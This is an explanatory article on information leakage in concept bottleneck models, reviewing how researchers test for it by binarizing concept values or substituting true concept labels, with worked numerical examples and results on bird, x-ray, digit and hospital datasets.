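# Testing concept bottleneck models for leakage by substituting binary or true concept values

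## Concept bottleneck models and information leakage

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that classifies an input in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts that people have named in advance, and then predicts the final label, called the task label, from those concepts alone. Given a photograph of a bird, a CBM estimates whether the wings are black, whether the bill is curved and so on, and predicts the species from these estimates. CBMs are appealing because a person can inspect the concept predictions. If a shadow has produced a high value for "black wings" and the species comes out wrong, a birdwatcher can find the mistake and correct it.

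This only works if the value for "black wings" represents black wings and nothing else, but it often contains more information. If one photograph gets 0.91 and another gets 0.99, the difference might reflect a wing that is harder to see, or it might encode the species. Leakage is information in the learned concept values beyond what the true concept labels contain. Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal it, so researchers test for it by replacing the learned values with either zeros and ones or the true labels, then measuring how the predictions change.

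### Architecture and training

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard form of the concept bottleneck model (CBM), although simpler versions existed by 2009. The model computes f(g(x)), where the concept encoder g maps the input x to one value per concept and the label predictor f maps those values to the task label. Much of the work on CBMs uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, annotated with attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues used 112 of these attributes as concepts and gave every bird the majority value for its species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having them.

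Two losses guide the training. The concept loss measures how far the concept values lie from the true concept labels, and the task loss measures how far the final prediction lies from the true task label. Independent training fits the two parts separately: the label predictor trains on true concepts and receives the encoder's outputs only at test time. In sequential training the encoder comes first, and the label predictor then trains on the finished encoder's outputs. Joint training fits both parts together by minimising

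task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ is the concept supervision weight. As λ approaches zero the concepts stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues picked the λ that gave the best task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high, which came to 0.01 on CUB. An error on any one bird attribute then costs a hundredth of what it would cost at λ = 1.

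Joint training appeared to improve species prediction without making concept prediction worse. The joint model had a species error of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one, and its concept error was if anything slightly lower (3.1% against 3.4%). Joint training thus closed most of the gap to an ordinary classifier without concepts, which had a species error of 17.5%.

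The form of the concept values also matters. Soft concepts are probabilities between 0 and 1. Logit concepts are the unbounded scores that a network converts into those probabilities. Hard concepts are exactly 0 or 1, usually after applying a threshold of 0.5. Koh and colleagues passed logits to the label predictor in their sequential and joint bird models. When they switched the joint model to probabilities, its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the conversion to probabilities makes optimisation harder, which may well be right, but probabilities also leave less room for information other than the concept.

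An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with its true label at test time. Its main purpose is to correct the model's mistakes. Someone who cannot tell two species of sparrow apart may still be able to see what colour the wing is, and in Koh and colleagues' experiments such corrections usually improved the final prediction. A radiologist can also use an intervention to check whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. Both uses assume that changing the value changes the concept and nothing else.

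### How leakage arises

Joint training directly rewards leakage. Any information about the task label that fits into a concept value can lower the task loss, and encoding it barely raises the concept loss, which is almost flat near the correct answer. The usual concept loss for binary concepts is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the concept's true label. If a concept is absent, values of 0.01 and 0.09 are both correct by any ordinary standard, and their losses are 0.010 and 0.094, a difference of 0.084. By comparison, the task loss falls by 0.693 when a label predictor goes from chance on a balanced two-way label to predicting it correctly with certainty.

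The running example for the tests of leakage puts these numbers to work. There are two concepts and one task label, each the result of a fair coin toss and all independent of one another. The encoder outputs exactly 0 or 1 for the second concept, always correctly. For the first concept it outputs one of four values:

| True first concept | Task label 0 | Task label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.01 | 0.09 |
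| Present | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%. The true concepts contain no information about the label, so a label predictor that uses only them can't exceed 50% task accuracy. But within each row of the table, the lower value goes with label 0 and the higher with label 1, and a label predictor that learns this pattern reaches 100% task accuracy. The predictor has to be nonlinear because the four values, from lowest to highest, belong to labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, and a single cut-off classifies at most three of them correctly.

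Training could settle on such a scheme, because the joint loss favours it over a wide range of λ. Averaged over the four cases, the leaky values add 0.052 to the concept loss and reduce the task loss by 0.693, compared with perfect concept values. The leaky encoder therefore has a lower joint loss than a perfectly clean one for every λ below about 13. In theory, even a larger λ might not prevent leakage, since the encoder could use 0.001 and 0.002 instead, which would add far less to the concept loss. In practice, the scheme is limited by whether the label predictor can tell such close values apart.

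Sequential training creates no such incentive, because the encoder is finished before any task label is used, but leakage still occurs as a by-product. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, attribute it to the geometry of classification, in which the probability of a concept depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". This distance varies with many features of the input that are unrelated to the named concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect as a projection that compresses the data into a few dimensions but preserves some of its structure. The label predictor then trains on these values and learns to use any information in them that correlates with the label. An independently trained label predictor cannot learn to use this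 extra information, because it receives only zeros and ones during training.

The extra information can be about the task label, which is called concepts-task leakage, or about other concepts, which is called interconcept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines both using mutual information, I(A; B), the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ its learned value and Y the task label. Concept i shows concepts-task leakage if I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), and interconcept leakage with respect to concept j if I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

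Leakage is only the information that a learned concept value carries beyond what the true value carries. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so even the true value for the wings carries some information about the tail. The running example has no such correlation. The true first concept carries 0 bits about the label, while its learned value carries 1 bit, the full entropy of a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Interconcept leakage is zero because neither value carries information about the second concept. If the small step between 0.01 and 0.09 encoded the second concept instead of the label, interconcept leakage would be positive and leakage about the label would be zero.

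### Incomplete concept sets

How much can leak about the label depends on how much the true concepts leave open. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) measures this: it is the uncertainty about the task label that remains once all the true concept labels are known. A concept set is incomplete if H(Y|C) is greater than 0. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage about the label as

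I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ, C).

The last term cannot be negative, so H(Y|C) is an upper bound on leakage. In the running example the bound is 1 bit, and the encoder leaks the full 1 bit. With a complete concept set, the bound is zero. A single concept value may still carry more information about the label than its own concept does, but the extra information can only come from the other concepts. This is called interconcept leakage.

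An incomplete concept set also makes leakage useful for accuracy. Suppose the task is to tell reptiles from other animals and nobody has labelled scales. The photograph shows the scales, but the label predictor receives only the values of the labelled concepts. Either the model loses accuracy, or the information about scales is encoded in the values of some other concept. Some designs add a side channel, an unlabelled representation of the input that reaches the label predictor alongside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incompleteness as normal in real datasets, since labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need.

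Espinosa Zarlenga uses a slightly different criterion for completeness, which requires I(Y; X | C), the information the input X adds about the label once the concepts are known, to be close to zero. This agrees with the H(Y|C) criterion if the input fully determines the label. If the label is partly random, H(Y|C) overstates how incomplete the concepts are, because some of the remaining uncertainty is noise that no encoder could capture from the input.

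Whether CUB's concept set is complete depends on which labels are used. With the majority-vote labels, each species has its own combination of attributes, so the concepts determine the species and the set is complete. CUB also has the original annotations, in which one crowd worker per photograph recorded what was visible. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on these per-image labels, and the best identified only 37.5% of the species. The two sets of labels disagree on about 18% of image–concept pairs. Some of this is annotator error, so Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the centre of a range, not a hard limit. But if a branch hides a bird's legs and the species label says the legs are black, an encoder can only get "black legs" right by inferring it from the rest of the bird.

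### The first demonstrations

The earliest evidence came from knee x-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used 36,369 images, with osteoarthritis severity grade as the task label and ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. They reasoned that a model with only one concept in its bottleneck should predict severity poorly, because any single concept gives little information about it. So they trained a one-concept model for each of the ten concepts and compared it with an oracle, a label predictor that receives that concept's true value.

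The oracle's typical error (root mean square error, on a scale from 0 to 3) was between 0.59 and 0.80 depending on the concept, while the jointly trained models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50. For the tenth concept, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44, hardly worse than the joint model's 0.42 with all ten concepts. The joint model could not have reached 0.44 from a value containing information about only the tenth concept. With all ten true concepts, the oracle's error fell to 0.16, so the full set is fairly close to complete. Cutting it to one concept created a large gap, and joint training closed about 40% of that gap on average. Margeloiu and colleagues used λ = 1, as Koh and colleagues had for the same data, and they concede that the result depends on that choice.

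They concluded that independent training may be the only kind that meets all the goals of a CBM. On prediction error, they judged both sequential and independent models to be about as good as the oracle, because neither kind of training gives the encoder an incentive to learn the task label. Their own results cast some doubt on this for sequential training, since the sequential model had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other. The differences were as large as 0.09, while the standard deviations were all below 0.01. There may be a harmless explanation, which is that a continuous estimate of a bone spur is a finer measurement than a radiologist's coarse grade, but the extra information would still count as leakage under the definition used here.

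Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a given output, and found that the value for a bird's wing pattern depended on the whole bird. The same was true with independent training, so the finding is more relevant to whether encoders use the right part of the image than to leakage through joint training. The researchers doubt that saliency methods are suited to this purpose.

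Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that sequential training leaks information even through concepts chosen to be useless. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test data, so both concepts were false for every image, and a label predictor given the true concept values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. A label predictor trained on the encoder's probabilities reached 69%. The probabilities for "four" were correlated with the main direction of variation among the images (−0.72), and this direction alone is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

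One might object that fours and fives have something to do with odd and even. Mahinpei and colleagues met this objection with concepts that mean nothing at all. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept as lying on one side of a plane. The digits were 0, 1, 6 and 7, the task was again odd or even, and each accuracy is a mean over ten runs:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
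|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network trained directly on the pixels reached 99%. Leakage, in the sense used here, shows in the gap between the columns, which grows from about 3 points to 14. The rise in the middle column is not leakage, because even these meaningless true labels contain some information about the digit. Which side of a random plane an image falls on depends partly on the digit it shows.

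The amount that leaks also depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts' meaning, such as whether concept scores are bounded. On an artificial task with three mutually exclusive concepts, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model with unbounded concept scores reached 95.9%, and the same design with scores squashed between 0 and 1 reached 89.5%. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that a CBM's task accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts are related to the task.

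Their last relevant experiment removes a concept that the task needs. Each data point has three independent coordinates, the concepts record whether each coordinate is positive, and the label is 1 if at least two of them are. A jointly trained CBM received labels for only the first two concepts. Those two determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time; otherwise the label depends on the missing third. The best possible accuracy from the true labels of the two concepts is therefore 75% (the paper's figure of 83% is too high). The limit for AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, is 0.875. A network given the true labels of the two concepts reached exactly that limit, while the CBM reached 0.999.

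When the model had only two of the three concepts, each of its concept values predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Each value also predicted the other value's concept with an AUC of about 0.65, although the concepts are independent. When the model had all three concepts, every value still predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67. An incomplete concept set therefore makes leakage worse, but interconcept leakage can also occur with a complete set.

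## Replacing concept probabilities with binary values

Binarization replaces each concept probability with 0 or 1, usually by a threshold of 0.5, and the tester measures how far task accuracy falls. If a model encodes the task label in the difference between 0.01 and 0.09, rounding both values to 0 removes that information. In its simplest forms, the test needs only task labels, not concept labels, so it requires less annotation than substituting the true concepts.

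### Three versions of the test

The quickest version binarizes the concept values at test time and leaves the label predictor unchanged. The drop in accuracy shows how much this predictor relies on what rounding removes. However, accuracy can drop even without leakage, because the predictor may never have received an exact 0 or 1 in training. Suppose the label is 1 if at least one of ten concepts is present, and the encoder always outputs 0.3 for an absent concept and 0.7 for a present one. The outputs sum to 3.0 if no concept is present and 3.4 if one is, so a predictor that compares the sum to a threshold of 3.2 is always right. After binarization, an image with one concept present has a sum of 1, and the same predictor gets it wrong, although nothing has leaked. With logit concepts, 0 and 1 are even less suitable replacements, since a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5. The tester has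 to use typical low and high scores instead.

Retraining avoids this problem. The tester keeps the encoder, trains a new label predictor on its binarized outputs and compares it with one trained on the soft outputs. In the example with ten concepts, the new predictor learns a different cut-off and is always right again. A binarized value is computed from the soft one, so it can't contain more information. With enough data and flexible enough predictors, the predictor trained on soft values therefore does at least as well as the other, and the gap between them measures how much better the soft values predict the label than the binarized ones do.

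The last version compares the model with a separately trained hard-concept model. This is the least controlled comparison, because the two models may also differ in encoder, type of label predictor and training time, any of which can widen or narrow the gap.

In the running example, task accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in all three versions. Binarization turns 0.01 and 0.09 into 0, and 0.91 and 0.99 into 1. Each binary value then occurs equally often with both labels, so the label predictor is right half the time, whether it is the old one, a retrained one, or a separate model trained on the true concepts.

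### Concepts that are useless by design

The test is cleanest on data where the experimenter knows that the concepts don't help predict the label. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues built several such datasets from clusters of points in a plane in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*. One of these, BLOBS, has four clusters. A horizontal line separates the two clusters with the concept from the two without it, and on each side one cluster has label 0 and the other has label 1, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. But on each side one cluster lies twice as far from the line as the other, and the encoder's probability depends on this distance.

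The label predictor was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the three training examples with the most similar concept values and takes the majority label. It needs no training, so a low score can't be due to a badly trained second network. On BLOBS, mean accuracy over 20 runs was 85.6% with soft concepts and 49.5% with hard concepts. Accuracy with soft concepts ranged from 64% to 96%, so the amount of leakage depended heavily on the training run.

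A second dataset, NOCONCEPTBLOBS, imitates the experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues removed the fours and fives. No point has the concept, so the encoder places its boundary beyond the data and every probability is low. The probabilities still vary with distance from that boundary. Accuracy was 98.1% with soft concepts and 47.4% with hard ones, an even larger gap than on the first dataset. On handwritten digits with the two concept digits removed, accuracy was 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones.

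When the two concept digits stayed in the data, soft concepts reached 64.2% accuracy and hard ones 59.6%. The true concepts allow about 60%, because they determine whether the digit is odd or even for about a fifth of the images, and guessing on the rest is right half the time. So the binarized values lost nothing here that the true concepts contain, and the 4.6-point gap between soft and hard concepts is a fair estimate of the leakage.

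### Rounding also removes uncertainty

On most data the accuracy gap is harder to interpret, because a probability between 0 and 1 has a legitimate use. A probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 45% of the images given 0.45 for black wings have black wings. A calibrated probability gives the label predictor information about the encoder's uncertainty, and rounding removes this along with any leaked information.

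Suppose a label is 1 if at least one of three concepts is present (y = c₁ OR c₂ OR c₃). For one image, the encoder gives each concept a calibrated probability of 0.45, and the concepts are independent given the image. Binarization turns all three values into 0, so the predicted label is 0. But the probability that all three concepts are absent is 0.55³, or about 17%, so the probability that the label is 1 is about 83%. Binarization therefore changes the prediction from the more likely label to the less likely one, even though the soft values contained only the encoder's uncertainty about the concepts.

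Retraining does not always help. Suppose half the images are like this one, while in the other half each concept has a probability of 0.01. A predictor that uses the soft values predicts 1 for the uncertain half and 0 for the rest, and is right 90% of the time. After binarization, every image has the same three zeros, so the best a predictor can do is always predict 0, which is right 57% of the time. The test therefore shows a gap of 33 points, even though leakage about the label, defined as I(Y; Ĉ | C), is zero because the true concepts determine the label.

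To address this problem, Lockhart and colleagues looked for concept values that keep the uncertainty without the leak, using Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, normally to prevent overfitting, and the Monte Carlo version leaves it on at test time. The encoder then runs many times on the same input and gives a slightly different output each time. One can average the probabilities from all the runs, or threshold each run's probabilities to 0 or 1 before averaging.

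Converting each run's probability to a binary vote before averaging can remove leaked information that averaging the probabilities would keep. If the encoder's outputs scatter closely around 0.01 for one image and around 0.09 for another, the averaged probabilities are still about 0.01 and 0.09, and the difference can still encode extra information. The votes are 0 in every run for both images, so both average 0. An image near the boundary gets mixed votes, say 40% for "present", and this share reflects the encoder's uncertainty.

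To test this, Lockhart and colleagues made two datasets in which doubt is informative. In AMBIGUOUSBLOBS the clusters with label 1 overlap slightly across the concept boundary, so an encoder that is a little unsure has some reason to expect label 1. In OVERLAPPINGBLOBS the clusters with label 0 lie on top of one another, and nobody could tell from the position of such a point whether it has the concept. Mean accuracies were:

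| Dataset | Soft | Hard | Averaged probabilities | Averaged votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOBS | 85.6% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 49.7% |
| NOCONCEPTBLOBS | 98.1% | 47.4% | 97.9% | 48.7% |
| AMBIGUOUSBLOBS | 99.5% | 48.6% | 99.8% | 59.5% |
| OVERLAPPINGBLOBS | 99.7% | 51.9% | 99.3% | 95.2% |

As intended, averaged votes stay at chance where the concepts are useless and do better than plain hard concepts where uncertainty helps. Averaged probabilities score about the same as ordinary soft concepts in every case, including on BLOBS, where the true concepts support only 50% accuracy.

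For AMBIGUOUSBLOBS, the votes recover 11 points of the 51-point gap between soft and hard concepts. Attributing the other 40 points to leakage probably overstates it, because votes can also discard legitimate uncertainty. If every run gives an image a probability below 0.5, the votes are all 0 whether the encoder's actual uncertainty is one in ten or one in a thousand, while a calibrated probability would distinguish the two. The 11 points may also include some leakage, because the share of votes near the boundary also depends on the distance to it and can in principle carry the same kind of information as a probability.

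It is also unclear which accuracy gains should count as leakage. In AMBIGUOUSBLOBS the true concepts are unrelated to the label, so any accuracy above 50% comes from information beyond the true concept labels, which is leakage as defined here. Lockhart and colleagues regard the same gain as proper reasoning about uncertainty. The two views don't conflict in the example with three concepts joined by OR, because the encoder's uncertainty matters only through concepts that determine the label. They conflict when the uncertainty itself predicts the label, for instance if photographs of a shy species tend to be blurred.

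### How much of the gap between soft and hard models is leakage

Outside such artificial data, soft models usually beat hard ones by a few points. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez attribute the gap to two shortcomings of hard models. The concept set may be incomplete, and the encoder may be unable to represent correlations between concepts. Soft models can compensate for both through leakage.

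Their hard model samples binary concept values instead of applying a threshold. Its label predictor is trained on true concepts. At test time, the model draws 200 sets of zeros and ones according to the encoder's probabilities, predicts a label from each set and averages the predictions. In the OR example, about 83% of the draws contain at least one 1, so the model correctly favours label 1. In the running example, it remains at 50% because a predictor trained on true concepts has not learned to use the difference between 0.01 and 0.09. Sampling therefore removes much of the uncertainty confound.

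Drawing binary values independently creates a problem when concepts are correlated. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. A quarter of the draws will have both and a quarter will have neither, although every animal in the training data had exactly one. A soft label predictor can learn that the pair (0.5, 0.5) means "one or the other". To give hard models the same ability, Havasi and colleagues used an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts one at a time and takes the values it has already drawn as additional input. Once it has drawn "fur", it can set the probability of "scales" to nearly zero.

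They compared the models on CUB and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. From the records, the models predicted an early warning score from 0 to 15, which hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. The 22 concepts were conditions such as "severe fever" that add points to the score. Both concept sets are complete, so any gap has to come from the encoder. Concept accuracy here is the share of cases in which the encoder gets every concept right. This is strict for CUB, which has 112 concepts, because an encoder that got each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right for only about 3% of the birds.

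| Model | Records: concepts | Records: score | CUB: concepts | CUB: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
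| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

On the hospital records, the best soft models lead the plain hard model by 1.4 points, and the autoregressive encoder recovers all of this and half a point more. On CUB, the lead is 3.2 points and the autoregressive encoder recovers 2.2 of them. With a complete concept set, an inflexible encoder therefore explains the whole gap on one dataset and about two thirds of it on the other. This means the gap in a binarization test does not necessarily measure information that the concepts lack. The 1.4 points on the hospital records cannot be such information, because the 22 concepts determine the score.

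The results on CUB are weaker evidence, because the soft and hard models differ in more than their concept values. The soft models had a linear label predictor and trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training data), while the hard models had a two-layer label predictor and trained for 150 epochs, or 200 with the autoregressive encoder. The encoders of the soft independent model and the plain hard model minimise the same loss, yet the soft model's encoder gets all the concepts right for 48.1% of birds and the hard model's for 68.0%. This difference is probably due to longer training and can't be due to leakage, since neither encoder was trained on species labels. On the hospital records, these models all trained for 20 epochs with label predictors of the same size, and the two encoders have identical concept accuracy.

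One result on CUB looks like severe leakage. With λ = 0.01, the joint model gets all the concepts right for only one bird in a thousand, yet it predicts the species correctly for 82.1%. Its concept values must carry information beyond the individual attributes they stand for, though this result doesn't show how much of that information is about the species and how much is about other attributes.

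To study incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concept groups, for instance on blood pressure and temperature but not heart rate. Hard models were now less accurate than soft ones, even with the autoregressive encoder. Adding a side channel of unlabelled binary values (20 for the records and 100 for CUB) raised their accuracy to the level of the soft joint model. Averaging out the side channel returned accuracy to that of the hard model without one. The side channel therefore appears to hold the same information that had leaked into the soft model's concept values, although keeping the unlabelled values separate does not make them easier to interpret.

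The side channel also yields a measure of how complete the concepts are, I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X). This is the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts supply. It is 1 if the input adds nothing to the concepts and 0 if the concepts carry no information about the label. To estimate it, the researchers use a small network to guess the side channel's values from the concepts alone, then compare how well the label can be predicted with the guessed values and with the real ones. Mahinpei and colleagues had already suggested that a gap between soft and hard concepts might mean that the concept set is irrelevant to the task or needs refining by an expert. Unlike the gap alone, the score distinguishes this problem from a poor encoder.

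### Locating leakage with decision trees

A gap in accuracy is a single number for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which images or concepts are responsible. Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to find them. A decision tree classifies an image through a series of questions, such as "Is the wing black?", and each series ends in a leaf that assigns one label. Two trees trained separately, one on hard concepts and one on soft concepts, can't always be compared part by part, because their questions may differ from the first split onward.

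Their method builds the soft tree by extending the hard one, which is trained on the true binary concepts and so cannot contain leakage. Each leaf of the hard tree holds training images that have the same values for all the concepts tested on the path to that leaf. For these images, the method replaces the true values of those concepts with the encoder's probabilities, keeps the other concepts binary, and tries to split the leaf further, using the same minimum number of images per leaf as the original tree. Any new split on a probability uses information that the true value of the concept did not provide.

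The size of the leak is the split's information gain, which is how much the split reduces uncertainty about the label. In the running example, suppose the original tree has split on the first concept. Each of its two leaves contains equal numbers of both labels, so the uncertainty in each is 1 bit. In the leaf where the concept is absent, the values are 0.01 and 0.09, and a cut between them separates the labels perfectly, so the information gain is 1 bit. The other leaf gives the same result.

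The method handles the uncertainty confound well because the images in a leaf share the true values of these concepts. In the OR example, the hard tree sorts the training images perfectly, so every leaf contains only one label, there is nothing left to split, and the measured leakage is correctly zero. For sequential models, Ragkousis and Parbhoo also calibrate the probabilities first, so that a person can read a split at 0.7 as a threshold on the encoder's confidence. They do not calibrate joint models, whose values no longer represent confidence.

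The demonstration used handwritten sixes, eights and nines, with the length, thickness and width of the digit as concepts, each divided into small, medium and large. The hard tree had 15 leaves, and only three could be extended with a sequentially trained encoder. The largest leak was in the value for "large length", with a gain of 0.230 bits and a rise in accuracy in its leaf from 44.9% to 57.7%. With a jointly trained encoder, six leaves could be extended, and in the same leaf the gain rose to 0.968 bits and accuracy to 80.7%.

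For example, on CUB with only 45 of the concepts available, the hard tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extension split them by the probability of a solid breast pattern, which was below 70% for most of the red-bellied birds and higher for the others. A birdwatcher can make sense of this rule, but could equally take it as a hint that the concept set lacks information about the head or belly.

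The method finds only part of the information that a fully soft tree can use. On the reduced CUB data, the hard tree identified 46.5% of species and the extended tree 47.4%, while an ordinary soft tree with the same encoder reached 55.6%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo present this as an advantage, because their tree confines leakage to a few leaves. But the information gain of the extensions is an incomplete measure of leakage, since it leaves most of the nine-point gap between the hard and soft trees unexplained. The method can also miss a leak entirely, because it uses a concept's probability only below a split on that concept. If the first concept in the running example is useless for the label, a tree that makes only worthwhile splits never uses it, and the leak goes undetected.

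### Leakage that survives binarization

All of these tests assume that rounded values are clean, but an encoder can also pass on information by getting concepts wrong. Let a concept be present in half of all cases, independently of a label that is also a fair coin toss. The encoder outputs only zeros and ones, and it is always right except when the concept is absent and the label is 1. In a fifth of those cases it outputs 1:

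| True concept | Label | Encoder output | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

Concept accuracy is 95%, which would alarm few people. An output of 1 now goes with label 1 in 30 of 55 cases, and an output of 0 goes with label 0 in 25 of 45, so a label predictor that repeats the concept value is right 55% of the time. The values are already binary, so binarization changes nothing and the test shows a gap of zero. Substituting the true concept values lowers accuracy to 50%. This is concepts-task leakage, which Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure by how much I(Ĉ; Y) exceeds I(C; Y). Here the learned value carries 0.007 bits of information about the label, and the true value carries none.

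A five-point effect is small for one concept but adds up over many. Suppose there are 100 concepts of this kind, independent of one another, and the encoder's mistakes are independent too. About 50 of the outputs are 1 when the label is 0, and about 60 when it is 1. A label predictor that counts the ones and uses a cut-off between 50 and 60 is right about 84% of the time, even though each concept is still 95% accurate and the true concepts would allow only guessing. Something similar could happen on CUB, which has 112 concepts, though they are far from independent.

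A baseline built on the true concepts can detect this, but binarization can't. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor on true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. By this measure, leakage is 5 points for the single concept and about 34 for the hundred. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes comparing a linear classifier trained on predicted concepts with one trained on true concepts. The comparison starts with the concepts least correlated with the label and adds the others step by step, so leakage through irrelevant concepts shows up before the relevant ones can mask it.

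### Can a hard model leak?

Published answers to this question contradict one another, mostly because "hard" means different things in different papers. Mahinpei and colleagues warned that leakage may always be a problem, whatever form the concept values take. They based this on the experiment with random planes, in which task accuracy rose as they added more meaningless hard concepts, up to 100. But the hard values in that experiment were the true labels of the random concepts, not thresholded predictions from an encoder. Accuracy rose because enough arbitrary binary concepts describe an image rather well, which isn't leakage in the sense used here.

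Later papers have often cited the experiment as if it were about predicted concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take it to show that hard concepts leak, but less than soft ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that hard concepts leaked significantly more. This reverses the result, in which soft concepts did better regardless of the number of concepts.

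Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) build more on it in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*. They count it as leakage whenever irrelevant concepts help to predict the label, even if every concept value is correct. To prevent this, they replace the trained label predictor with a fixed table of which concepts belong to which class. Their worry is reasonable, because nobody learns much from an explanation made of 100 random questions. But the problem is the choice of concepts, and replacing the values can't reveal it, because the true values would predict the digits just as well.

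At the other extreme, Parisini and colleagues write that "by definition no leakage can be present in hard CBMs". They reserve the term for models with both binary concepts and independent training, which does not reward the encoder for encoding the label or let the label predictor learn a code. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a model hard if its label predictor receives binarized predictions. Binary values alone do not rule out leakage, as the example with 95% concept accuracy shows, because a label predictor trained on the encoder's outputs can learn to use the encoder's errors.

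Independent training prevents that learning, but it does not guarantee that the errors are unrelated to the label. In a modified example, the true concept agrees with the label in 60% of cases, and both values of each are still equally common. A label predictor trained on true concepts learns to repeat the concept value and is right 60% of the time. The concept is absent and the label is 1 in a fifth of all cases. If the encoder wrongly outputs 1 in a quarter of these, concept accuracy is again 95%, but task accuracy rises to 65%, five points above the highest accuracy possible from the true concept. This happens even though the model is hard in the strict sense of Parisini and colleagues and the label predictor has learned nothing about the encoder.

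An encoder could make such errors without being trained on task labels. For example, if it predicts the features of hidden legs from the rest of the bird, its mistakes will tend to vary with the species. These mistakes could just as easily lower accuracy as raise it, and independent training gives no reason to expect that they will raise it. Parisini and colleagues are therefore right about what training encourages, but their claim is too strong if applied to every trained model.

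## Replacing predicted concepts with their true labels

Binarizing the predicted concepts keeps the encoder's mistakes and any information they carry. Substituting the true labels removes both, because the label predictor then receives nothing that the encoder computed. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls this an operational test of faithfulness, since the true values should improve a CBM's predictions if it relies on what its concepts mean. The test requires concept labels for every test input, and its result depends on several factors besides leakage.

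### Running a full intervention

A full intervention takes three steps:

1. Run the trained model on the test data and record its task accuracy.
2. For each input, replace every concept value with its true label and leave the label predictor unchanged.
3. Run the label predictor on these values and record the accuracy again.

Two models with the same label predictor have the same accuracy after the replacement, even if their encoders differ. The test therefore detects leakage only indirectly, through what the label predictor learned in training. In the running example, the predictor learned that 0.01 goes with label 0 and 0.99 with label 1. It will probably treat an exact 0 or 1 like the nearest value from training, predicting label 0 if the concept is absent and label 1 if it is present. Accuracy then falls from 100% to 50%, because the label is independent of the concept.

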